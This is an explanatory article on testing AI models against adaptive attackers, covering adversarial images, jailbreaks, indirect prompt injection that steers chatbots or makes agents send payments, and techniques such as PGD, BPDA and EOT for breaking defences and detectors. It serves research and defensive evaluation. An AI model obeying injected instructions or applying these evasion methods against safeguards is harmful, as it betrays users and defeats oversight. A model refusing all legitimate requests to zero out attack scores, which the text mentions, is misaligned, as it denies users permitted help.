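# Evaluating adversarial robustness of AI models against adaptive attackers

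## What is an adversarial input, and what makes an attacker adaptive?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps behaving correctly when someone designs its inputs to make it fail. Such inputs are called adversarial inputs, or usually "adversarial examples" in research on classifiers. In 2004 researchers showed that spammers could get past the simple classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces this history in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. It adds that researchers have repeatedly published defences that they tested against fairly weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke. Whether a defence is meant to detect adversarial inputs, resist them or recover from them, its test results therefore depend heavily on who attacked it.

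The best-known adversarial input is an altered photograph of a panda that an image classifier labels "gibbon". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy presented it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed the photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees no difference. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example.

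With a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the attacker writes text instead. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to break its developer's rules. If the model refuses a plain request for dangerous instructions, the user might recast the request as a scene in a novel, or encode it in a cipher that the model can decode but that its safety training never covered.

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without talking to the model, by planting instructions in material the model will later read for someone else, such as a web page or an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that text invisible to human visitors could steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot when a user opened the chatbot beside the page. Language models are vulnerable to this because, as NIST points out, they receive data and instructions through the same channel. Criminals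 now use the technique too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents (models that act through tools such as browsers) send cryptocurrency payments. By October, the firm Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant, as reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

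Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different behaviour from the model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, note that refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, because the user is the adversary. Under prompt injection, the user is honest and still wants the job done, so an agent that drops the whole task stops the attack but fails the user.

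### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple linear classifier to explain how an invisible change to an input can fool a model. The classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the products to get a score, and picks a label by the score's sign. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels gives it 3,072 input values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, a positive score means "cat", and the picture scores +0.5. The attacker may change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031.

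The best plan is to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one, each by the full 8/255. (This ignores values already at 0 or 1, which have less room to move.) A single change shifts the score by only 0.0003. But all 3,072 of them push the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

The score drops from +0.5 to −0.46, so the model no longer classifies the image as a cat, although no single value has changed visibly. In general, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where ε is the largest change allowed per value, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. An attacker can therefore shift the score further at the same ε when the image has more pixels.

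Random noise of the same size does almost nothing to this classifier. If the attacker chose each sign at random, most of the pushes would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.017, about 55 times less. For the same reason, trying a model on many random inputs is a poor way to find its worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately.

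Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a real linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original images, and 99% after they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. The shifts are visible, but people can still read the digits.

It is less clear whether the same account explains deep neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are close enough to linear for the reasoning to apply, and the fast attack they derived from it did fool the networks they tried. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and found that the networks were markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the assumption predicts. The example shows how small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

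### Threat models

A claim that a model is robust is incomplete without a threat model, which states the assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and budget. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Some errors may also matter more than others. The maker of a malware scanner, for example, worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious. For prompt injection against an agent, He and colleagues define the goal as getting the agent to complete the attacker's task while it works on a legitimate task for its user.

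The attacker's knowledge is what they can find out about the model and its defence, and the permitted changes are what they may alter. In the threat model used by He et al., the attacker can write anything into the material the agent retrieves, but cannot edit the developer's instructions, the user's request or the model's weights.

An attacker's budget is the effort available for an attack, measured in computing time or queries to the model. (Papers on images often use "perturbation budget" to mean the size of the permitted change instead.) *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard automated attack on language models that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all, to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens, the word fragments in which such models process text.

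The attacker must also stay within these terms. If a defender claims robustness to changes up to a stated size, an attack that uses larger or different changes may be worth knowing about, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as breaking the defense.

### How far may the attacker go?

For images, researchers usually limit the change with a norm, a measure of its overall size. Write δ for the list of changes to the individual values. Two norms dominate:

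- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, so a limit of ε means that no value may change by more than ε.
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.

The L-infinity limit allows a small change to every value, while the L2 limit caps the total size of the change and lets the attacker concentrate it in a few values. In the linear example, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74. With the same L2 limit, an attacker could instead turn one pixel from black to white, which has a length of √3, or about 1.73. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 would not allow that change.

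Neither norm describes a real attacker well. Someone who wants to fool a system that reads road signs can put stickers on a sign without keeping the change small under either norm. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-limited setting is highly restricted, but defend robustness in it as a necessary condition, because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones, though withstanding tiny changes proves much less. Limiting the size of the change also makes the question precise. The assumption is that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows, so any change of label must be an error.

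In text, the number of edits tells us little about whether two prompts mean the same thing. Adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve it even if every word changes. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) make this point about text distance measures generally in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. A jailbreak also usually has no original prompt it must stay close to, so an attacker can use any prompt that works. Rando, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that studies of language models almost always leave the attack space unbounded for this reason, and that even then it is unclear what should count as an attack. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence produces harmful text but reveals no new weakness.

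### Gradients, access and PGD

In the linear example, the attacker could find the best change directly from the weights. A neural network has no single weight per pixel, so the attacker uses the gradient instead. During training, a loss function L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows how to adjust the weights to reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. This shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.

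Goodfellow and colleagues took one full-sized step of ε in that direction. On a linear classifier the single step is already optimal. On a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a large step can land somewhere useless. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made central to both attack and defence, takes many small steps and corrects course after each:

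xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and α the step size. The sign function keeps only whether each value should go up or down. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest permitted image. Under an L-infinity limit, it clips any value more than ε from the original to the edge of its permitted range, and any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest valid pixel value. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, four steps in the same direction bring a value to its limit, and the projection cancels a fifth step. Under an L2 limit, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself and scales the total change down whenever its length exceeds the limit.

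PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted image, because it can get stuck on a local peak of the loss. Attackers therefore restart it from random points within the limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times for each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their results are good evidence for this conjecture on the two small image collections they used. The results cannot rule out rare, much higher peaks, as they acknowledged, and do not apply to attackers who use something other than gradients.

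An attacker needs the model's weights to compute a gradient, and white-box access provides them. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who see the model's numerical scores from those who see only the final text or label. Scores are useful to an attacker because they show whether a failed attempt came close. "Grey-box" access covers the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Limiting attackers to black-box access does not protect an image classifier well, since they can estimate the gradient from repeated queries, or run PGD on their own model and hope that the resulting input also fools the target.

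White-box access to a language model helps an attacker less than one might expect. The attacker can't change a word slightly, as they could a pixel's brightness, so they must round each gradient step to an actual token and may lose its benefit. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend changing the wording directly, using automated search, reinforcement learning or human testers.

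### Static and adaptive attackers

A static attack is fixed before the attacker knows the defence, for instance a prompt from a published collection. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. He et al. distinguish the two by feedback. Their static attacker writes the injection in advance and never queries the target, while their adaptive attacker watches what the deployed agent does and revises the injection. Carlini et al. emphasise design, and expect the attacker to ask why a defence might stop existing attacks and then build an attack that the defence would not stop.

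Whether an attacker is adaptive is a separate question from how much access they have to the model. The adaptive attackers in He et al. are black-box, while someone who has every weight but only runs PGD on its default settings is not adaptive. The distinction matters when a defence works by gradient masking, which hides or distorts the gradients without removing the adversarial inputs. Standard PGD then fails and the defence looks strong, but an attacker who knows about the masking can get around it by choosing a different loss function or estimating the gradients from queries. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict their environment, applies the strict rule that a study testing only a fixed perturbation on a fixed defence is non-adaptive and cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence.

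The choice between static and adaptive attacks changes results a great deal. Nasr et al. attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates (the share of attack goals achieved) near zero, and exceeded 90% against most of them. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a detector that had blocked every static injection on one model let 28.0% succeed once the attacker adapted the injections. He et al. took the most successful attack on each defence for a small open model and found an average success rate of 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. To save computing, they ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases chosen as vulnerable, compared with 420 cases for the static attacks, so some of this last gap may come from the choice of cases.

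A failed adaptive attack is, by itself, weak evidence that a defence is robust. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, describes an attempted adaptive attack in which the optimiser in most cases never achieved a single success, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly claims robustness only to static attacks.

The usual reason for assuming that the attacker knows the defence is Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a system's security should not depend on hiding its design. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set it out in 1883. Designs leak, and a defence that relies on secrecy then fails. The assumption is also safer for testing, because a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand one who knows nothing about it, but the reverse does not follow.

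The principle allows secrets, just as a cipher has a public algorithm and a private key. Carlini and colleagues require that the secret be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh random numbers drawn for each input meet this requirement, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting what the model should have produced from the output.

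Carlini and colleagues think it unreasonable to count on the algorithm staying secret. One can object that most real attackers know very little, and that a spam filter, for example, needs to stop only the spammers it actually faces. Carlini and colleagues partly agree, accepting that an evaluation aimed at a specific adversary without direct access to the model will look different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car. Nasr and colleagues are similarly strict about computing power. If a cluster of graphics processors can break a defence in 24 hours, they accept that the attack now requires more computation, but they would not call the defence secure in the way that a good cipher is.

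## How do detection, resistance and recovery differ, and how is each measured?

Suppose someone sticks a patch on a stop sign to make a self-driving car's image classifier read it as a speed limit sign. A car that detects the attack raises an alarm, and can slow down or hand control to the driver. A car that resists the attack still reads "stop", possibly without detecting the patch. A car that recovers misreads the sign at first and then returns to correct behaviour. Recovery can take the form of correction, where the car goes on to identify this particular sign correctly, or repair, where its maker changes the model so that such patches stop working.

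A system can succeed at one goal and fail at another. Detecting a patch on a road sign does not enable a car to read the sign, and if a car resists most patches without detecting them, its maker gets no warning when a new kind fools it.

### Other ways to divide defences

The division into detection, resistance and recovery is not standard, and NIST alone uses several others. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It groups defences for classifiers by method, such as adversarial training (training on attacked inputs) or formal verification (proving that no permitted change fools the model). It groups defences for language models mostly by life-cycle stage. Detecting harmful exchanges and fixing a weakness after an attack both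 fall under deployment, alongside measures such as query limits.

NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021), a guide for engineers, sets four goals: anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt. A system withstands an attack if its essential functions keep running, whether or not anyone detects the attack. This resembles resistance, but a system that withstands an attack may run in a degraded state, while a model that resists one must still give the right answer. Repair falls partly under "recover" and partly under "adapt". Detection is not a separate goal, because the guide is based on the assumption that intruders will get in and may stay hidden for months.

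Sources define "resilience" differently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its general AI risk management framework, defines it as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, and treats it as part of security. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) treats security and resilience as complementary, with security preventing and detecting intrusions and resilience covering recovery and adaptation afterwards.

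The nearest match to these three terms is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies these functions to AI. Protect corresponds roughly to resistance, while Respond and Recover together cover most of recovery. But the functions organise the work of a whole company or agency, and do not define a score for a model. The profile was also unfinished in November 2026, when the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed it as under review after public comment.

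### Resistance: robust accuracy and attack success rate

The usual measure of resistance in image classifiers is robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, define it as follows:

robust accuracy = (test inputs that the model labels correctly under every permitted change) ÷ (all test inputs)

This measure uses the worst case for each input. If the model gets even one of a million permitted variants of a picture wrong, the picture counts as a failure. Croce and colleagues instead score ordinary corruptions, such as fog or blur, by average accuracy, because no attacker chooses them to fool the model.

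No one can try every permitted change to a picture, and computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so exact methods do not scale to large models. Researchers instead run attacks, which give an upper bound on the true figure because changes the attacks did not try might still succeed. Mathematical certificates, which prove that no permitted change can alter the answer for a given input, give a lower bound.

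In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, a model labels 900 correctly without an attack. Attack A fools it on 300 of those 900 and attack B on 250, including 100 images on which both succeed. Together they fool it on 450, leaving 450 correct, so robust accuracy is at most 45%. If a certificate covers 300 images, robust accuracy is at least 30%. Averaging the model's accuracy under the two attacks would give 62.5%, but that is its expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one attack at random and never tries the other.

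The measured bound can be far from the true value. Croce and colleagues report a model that scored 18.5% under their standard set of attacks. When they gave one of those attacks 30 random starting points instead of one, the same model's score fell to 7.4%.

Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the attacker succeeds, and its value depends on what the tester counts. In the invented test, the model mislabels 550 of the 1,000 attacked images, a rate of 55%. It had already mislabeled 100 of those before the attack, so counting only the 900 it originally got right gives 450 out of 900, or 50%. Either figure is reasonable if the tester states which one it is. A targeted attack usually has a lower success rate than an untargeted one.

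Jailbreaks and prompt injections often have no single correct answer to compare with, so the main measure is attack success rate (ASR), and a judge decides whether each attack achieved its goal. Using a more lenient judge or allowing more attempts can raise the ASR even when the model is unchanged. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, therefore records each attack result with its target model, judge, access assumptions and attempt budget. It does not treat a high ASR as stronger evidence when the judge or budget is unclear.

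### Detection: two error rates and a base rate

A detector typically gives each input a suspicion score and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. Two rates describe its performance at that threshold:

- True positive rate = flagged attacks ÷ all attacks
- False positive rate = flagged harmless inputs ÷ all harmless inputs

Lowering the detection threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs, so neither rate means much without the other. A single accuracy figure can't replace them, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) warns that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or entirely useless. Suppose a test has 500 attacks and 500 harmless inputs. A detector that flags 100 attacks and no harmless inputs is right on 600 inputs, and so is one that flags 450 attacks and 350 harmless inputs. The first could run without disrupting legitimate users,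 but the second would reject 70% of their inputs. The paper recommends reporting at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the full ROC curve, which plots one rate against the other.

Even 1% can be far too high, because attacks are rare in most real traffic. Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and runs a detector with a 95% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate:

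- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106. If staff spend one minute on each alarm, they need 168 hours to find those 95 attacks. If the service blocks flagged requests automatically, it turns away 9,999 harmless ones. To make half the alarms real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Yet on a balanced test of 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests, the same detector would raise 95 true alarms and one false one, so about 99% of its alarms would be real.

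*Feature Squeezing* (2017) raised the same concern about a detector for altered images, since real inputs are mostly harmless. It set the threshold using only harmless images, so that the detector would flag no more than 5% of them. The false positive rate therefore doesn't depend on which attacks the tester chose, although 5% would still mean about 50,000 false alarms in the example above.

### When the model has a detector in front of it

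When a model is protected by a detector, an attacker has to get past both. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) criticises earlier studies for scoring detection separately from whether the attack worked, and counts an attack as successful only if it affects the model's prediction and evades detection.

joint success rate = (attacks that the detector passes and the model gets wrong) ÷ (all attacks)

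The true positive rate cannot replace this figure, because missing an attack does no harm if the attack would have failed anyway. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) makes this point and reports the joint figure as the "undetected rate". Detecting failed attacks can still warn the defender that someone is probing the system.

A second invented example shows what happens when the attacker adapts. A tester sends 1,000 attacked inputs to a guarded model, then redesigns the attack to avoid the detector and sends 1,000 more. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a different system whose detector catches nothing.

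| Test | Flagged | Passed, model right | Passed, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 900 | 40 | 60 |
| Adapted attack | 300 | 50 | 650 |
| Other system, no working detector | 0 | 940 | 60 |

After adaptation, the detection rate falls from 90% to 30% and the joint success rate rises from 6% to 65%.

The first and last rows have the same joint success rate of 6%, but describe very different systems. In the first, protection depends almost entirely on the detector and fails once the attacker learns to avoid it. In the last, the model itself withstands 94% of the attacks, so evading the detector doesn't help the attacker. A developer could weaken the model, tighten the detector and report the same score. To measure the model's own resistance, the tester must also run it on the 900 inputs that the detector flagged and record its responses.

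The joint rate also depends on the detector's threshold, since a detector that flags everything would bring it to zero. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) therefore uses SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the threshold is set so that the detector flags N% of harmless inputs. Fixing this false positive rate makes detectors easier to compare, but different combinations of model and detector failures can still produce the same score. In the paper's example, an SR@5 of 94% could mean that the model gave the attacker's label for 94% of inputs and the detector caught none, or that the model gave it every time and the detector caught 6%.

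The joint criterion assumes that the attacker wants a wrong answer, but some attackers may want a false alarm instead, for example to get a competitor's posts blocked or to make staff switch the detector off. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) presents an attack that alters a text so that the detector flags it while the classifier still labels it correctly. In one test on news articles, the detector wrongly flagged 685 texts, of which the classifier labelled 673 correctly. The detector also made some mistakes before the attack, so the attack did not cause all 685 false alarms. The joint criterion would count all 673 as failed attacks, so the threat model has to state whether a false alarm counts as a success for the attacker.

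### Recovery: correcting an input or repairing the system

Correction tries to restore the right answer for an attacked input, for instance by removing the attacker's changes from an image before classifying it again. It is measured by how much accuracy it restores on attacked inputs and how much it loses on clean ones. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly, but only 200 after an attack. With correction, it labels 700 of the attacked images and 870 of the clean ones correctly. Correction has restored 500 of the 700 correct answers lost to the attack, or 71%, but the model now gets 30 fewer clean images right.

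If a system corrects every input before answering, an outside observer cannot tell correction from resistance. The tester should then attack the combined system and report its robust accuracy. The restored share still measures how much the correction step contributes to the result, but the tester must measure it using attacks that take that step into account.

Repair means changing a system after someone finds a new attack, so that the attack fails in future. Evaluators measure how long the developer takes, how many examples of the attack the developer needs, and how much retraining the fix requires. The repaired model must also stay accurate on clean inputs and keep its resistance to older attacks.

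Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue for measuring repair. They observe that most defences for image classifiers target small changes under the L2 or L-infinity norm, while real attackers can also shift colours, distort shapes or add artificial weather. Training against several attacks at once had not solved the problem. On a benchmark with a wide range of attacks, the best defence had a robust accuracy of only 3.3% under the attack that hurt it most. Dai and colleagues argue that if new kinds of attack keep appearing, no single model is likely to withstand them all. But under the usual definition of robustness, the defender has lost once an attack succeeds, and can only start again with another defence.

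Their alternative, adversarial resilience, adds time to the definition. Let t′ be the moment when attackers discover a new attack. The defender then has to meet four conditions:

- Old attacks: at t′, the error on previously known attacks is at most δₖ.
- New attack on arrival: at t′, the error with the new attack included is at most δᵤ, a looser limit than δₖ or equal to it.
- Repair: by t′ + Δt, the error on old and new attacks together is at most δₖ.
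- Clean inputs: the error on unattacked inputs never exceeds δ_c.

In a hypothetical example, the limits are 40% for δₖ, 70% for δᵤ, 10% for δ_c and seven days for Δt. If a new attack raises a model's error from 35% to 65%, the developer has seven days to bring it back to 40% or less. A patch that stops the new attack but makes the model vulnerable to an old one again would fail the third condition.

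A simple calculation supports the argument that repair speed matters. If attackers try a new attack 100 times a day, a model that fails 65% of the time and takes seven days to repair lets through 455 attacks before the repair. A model that fails 90% of the time but takes one day to repair lets through 90. The first model has higher robust accuracy, but the second suffers far less harm. The definition by Dai and colleagues would also favour the first, because it limits error and repair time separately instead of adding up the damage, and 90% exceeds its limit for a newly arrived attack. But fast repair helps little when a single success is irreversible, as when an agent sends away someone's savings, so resistance still has to come first for such uses.

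Recovery time also depends on when the clock starts. Under adversarial resilience, it starts when the attacker discovers the attack, and the defender sees only the attacked inputs that arrive. Dai and colleagues also propose an easier version, continual adaptive robustness, in which the clock starts when the defender learns how the attack works, perhaps from a published paper. If an attack goes unnoticed for 30 days and the developer then fixes it in two, the repair time is 32 days by the first clock and two by the second. Slow detection can therefore lengthen recovery even when retraining is quick.

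Dai and colleagues describe several obstacles to the harder version. The defender has neither correct labels nor clean originals for the attacked inputs. Training on attacked inputs usually takes many examples, and a model may lose its old defences as it learns new ones. An attacker who knows that the system learns from its inputs can also feed it examples chosen to damage it, which is known as poisoning. Even the easier version had no dedicated research when they wrote, and they warned that a benchmark comparing accuracy before and after each update would not measure how long the update took. They make a good case for measuring repair but do not show that fast repair is achievable.

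### What the defence costs when nobody attacks

A developer can easily improve any of these attack scores without building a better defense. A detector that flags everything catches all attacks, and a language model that refuses every request has a jailbreak success rate of zero. A developer can repair a jailbreak about chemistry by blocking all questions about chemistry. Robust accuracy is somewhat harder to cheat, because a classifier that labels every picture a cat gets only the cats right, but it too is a poor measure of how well the model does on ordinary pictures.

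Testers therefore need to report performance on harmless inputs alongside the results for each of the three goals. For a classifier, this means clean accuracy, which RobustBench lists next to robust accuracy. For a chatbot or an agent, it means usefulness, such as the share of legitimate requests it answers or tasks it completes. Classification errors and false alarms also combine. If a classifier is right on 95% of clean images and its detector flags 5% of them at random, only about 90% of clean images are both accepted and labeled correctly.

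Vassilev and colleagues recommend evaluating such properties together and plotting defences on a chart with one axis for each. Suppose defence A has 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, B has 85% and 55%, and C has 84% and 50%. C is worse than B on both measures, so there is no reason to choose it on these figures. The choice between A and B depends on how common attacks are and how harmful each kind of error is. If all errors are equally harmful, A is better as long as fewer than half of inputs are attacks. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, B is better once attacks exceed about 1% of inputs.

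## How is an adaptive attack built, and how can one tell that it was strong enough?

A defender can beat any fixed attack without making a model safer. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compares this to changing a cipher that shifts every letter forward by 13 places. Anyone can break that cipher by shifting the letters back. Changing the shift to 14 defeats the old attack, but the new cipher is no stronger, because the attacker only has to change one number.

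An attack meant to be adaptive can still be too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 published defences using only known techniques in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although nearly all of the defences' designers had already run adaptive attacks. A common mistake was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

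### From a weakness to an objective

Tramèr and colleagues begin by reading a defence's paper and source code for reasons it might fail. They then write an objective (a loss function for the attack to maximise) and choose a method to maximise it. If the attack fails, they repeat both steps using what they learned. They keep each attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent, because it is easier to work out why a simple attack failed.

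Complicated defences often depend on only one or two of their parts. If five models vote on a label, for example, the attacker only has to fool three of them. The final input must still get past the whole defence, so the attack's objective has to cover every part that could stop it.

Combining the parts badly can ruin an attack. Suppose that a classifier has a detector in front of it. Let c be the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the right one, so the classifier is wrong when c is positive. Let d be the detector's threshold minus the input's suspicion score, so the input passes when d is positive. The attacker needs both to be positive, and has two candidates:

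| Candidate | c | d | c + d | Smaller of c and d | Does the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −3 | 7 | −3 | No, the detector flags it |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

An attacker who maximises c + d will choose A and fail, even with a perfect search method. Tramèr and colleagues call such an objective inconsistent, because a higher value does not mean a stronger attack. The smaller of c and d is a consistent objective, since it is positive exactly when the attack succeeds.

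Even a consistent objective may be hard to maximise, and reformulating it sometimes helps. Against detectors, Tramèr and colleagues often pick an ordinary image from another class and alter the input until one of the model's inner layers represents the two almost identically. A detector that accepts the ordinary image will then probably accept the altered one too.

### Gradient masking

Gradient descent also needs a useful gradient, and a defence can remove it without removing any adversarial inputs, just by multiplying the model's scores by a large number. When the model classifies an input correctly, this pushes the probability of the correct label towards 1, and the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss function, shrinks towards zero.

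Suppose a model scores an image for two labels, and the correct label's score is one point higher. The model gives that label a probability of about 73%. If the designer multiplies every score by 1,000, the model makes the same decision on every image, but the correct label's probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. PGD then leaves every pixel unchanged.

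Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published model. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under an attack that used cross-entropy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. An attack with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores brought it down to 41.16%. They call this loss the difference of logits ratio (DLR), "logits" being the model's raw scores:

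DLR = −(z_y − z_other) ÷ (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, z_other is the highest score of any other label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct label scores 5 and the other two score 4 and 1, the DLR is −(5 − 4) ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.25. The DLR becomes positive when a wrong label has the highest score.

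Changing the loss doesn't help if the defence itself breaks the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which this happens:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence contains a step such as rounding.
- Stochastic gradients vary with random choices that the defence makes for each input.
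- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, usually because the defence repeats a computation many times.

### BPDA: replacing a step that has no gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a remedy for shattered gradients. Suppose that a defence rounds each pixel value to one decimal place before classifying the image, so 0.43 becomes 0.4. Raising the pixel to 0.431 makes no difference to the rounded value, so the slope of the rounding step is 0. The chain rule multiplies this slope by the gradient of the classifier's loss at the rounded value. If that gradient is +2, the attacker gets:

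- With the true slope: 2 × 0 = 0
- With BPDA: 2 × 1 = 2

BPDA replaces the rounding step with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. This is a reasonable substitute because 0.4 is close to 0.43. The attacker now knows that the pixel should go up, and raises it in steps of 2/255 from 0.43 to about 0.438, 0.446 and 0.454. The first two steps have no effect on the classifier, but the third takes the rounded value to 0.5, so moving the pixel by only 0.024 changes the classifier's input by 0.1.

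Rounding blocks some of the attacker's changes. Under a limit of 8/255, a pixel that starts at 0.40 stays between 0.369 and 0.431 and always rounds to 0.4. BPDA lets the tester test whether the remaining changes can fool the model.

The attacker uses the substitute only on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The forward pass, which computes the prediction, still includes the real rounding step. Athalye and colleagues found that using a substitute on both passes failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps than ordinary gradient descent, because each step is only approximately right.

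Testers sometimes use BPDA when a gradient exists but takes a lot of time and memory to compute. One such case is diffusion-based purification, in which an image generator tries to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes an attack that avoids this computation by treating the whole purifier as the identity function, which ignores how changes in the image affect the purifier's output. If the attack fails, this shortcut may be the reason, so the failure is weaker evidence of robustness than it would be with the exact gradient.

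Athalye and colleagues handle vanishing and exploding gradients with a change of variables called reparameterisation. Suppose a defence adjusts an image in a loop of 50 rounds before classifying it, and each round halves the gradient. Less than a quadrillionth of the gradient is left at the end. The attacker can avoid differentiating the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. If g is the loop and f is the classifier, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function chosen so that g(h(z)) = h(z). They can then adjust z using the gradient of f(h(z)).

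### EOT: averaging over randomness

Some defences randomly resize, shift or add noise to each image. An attack computed for one random draw may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for an input that works on average:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

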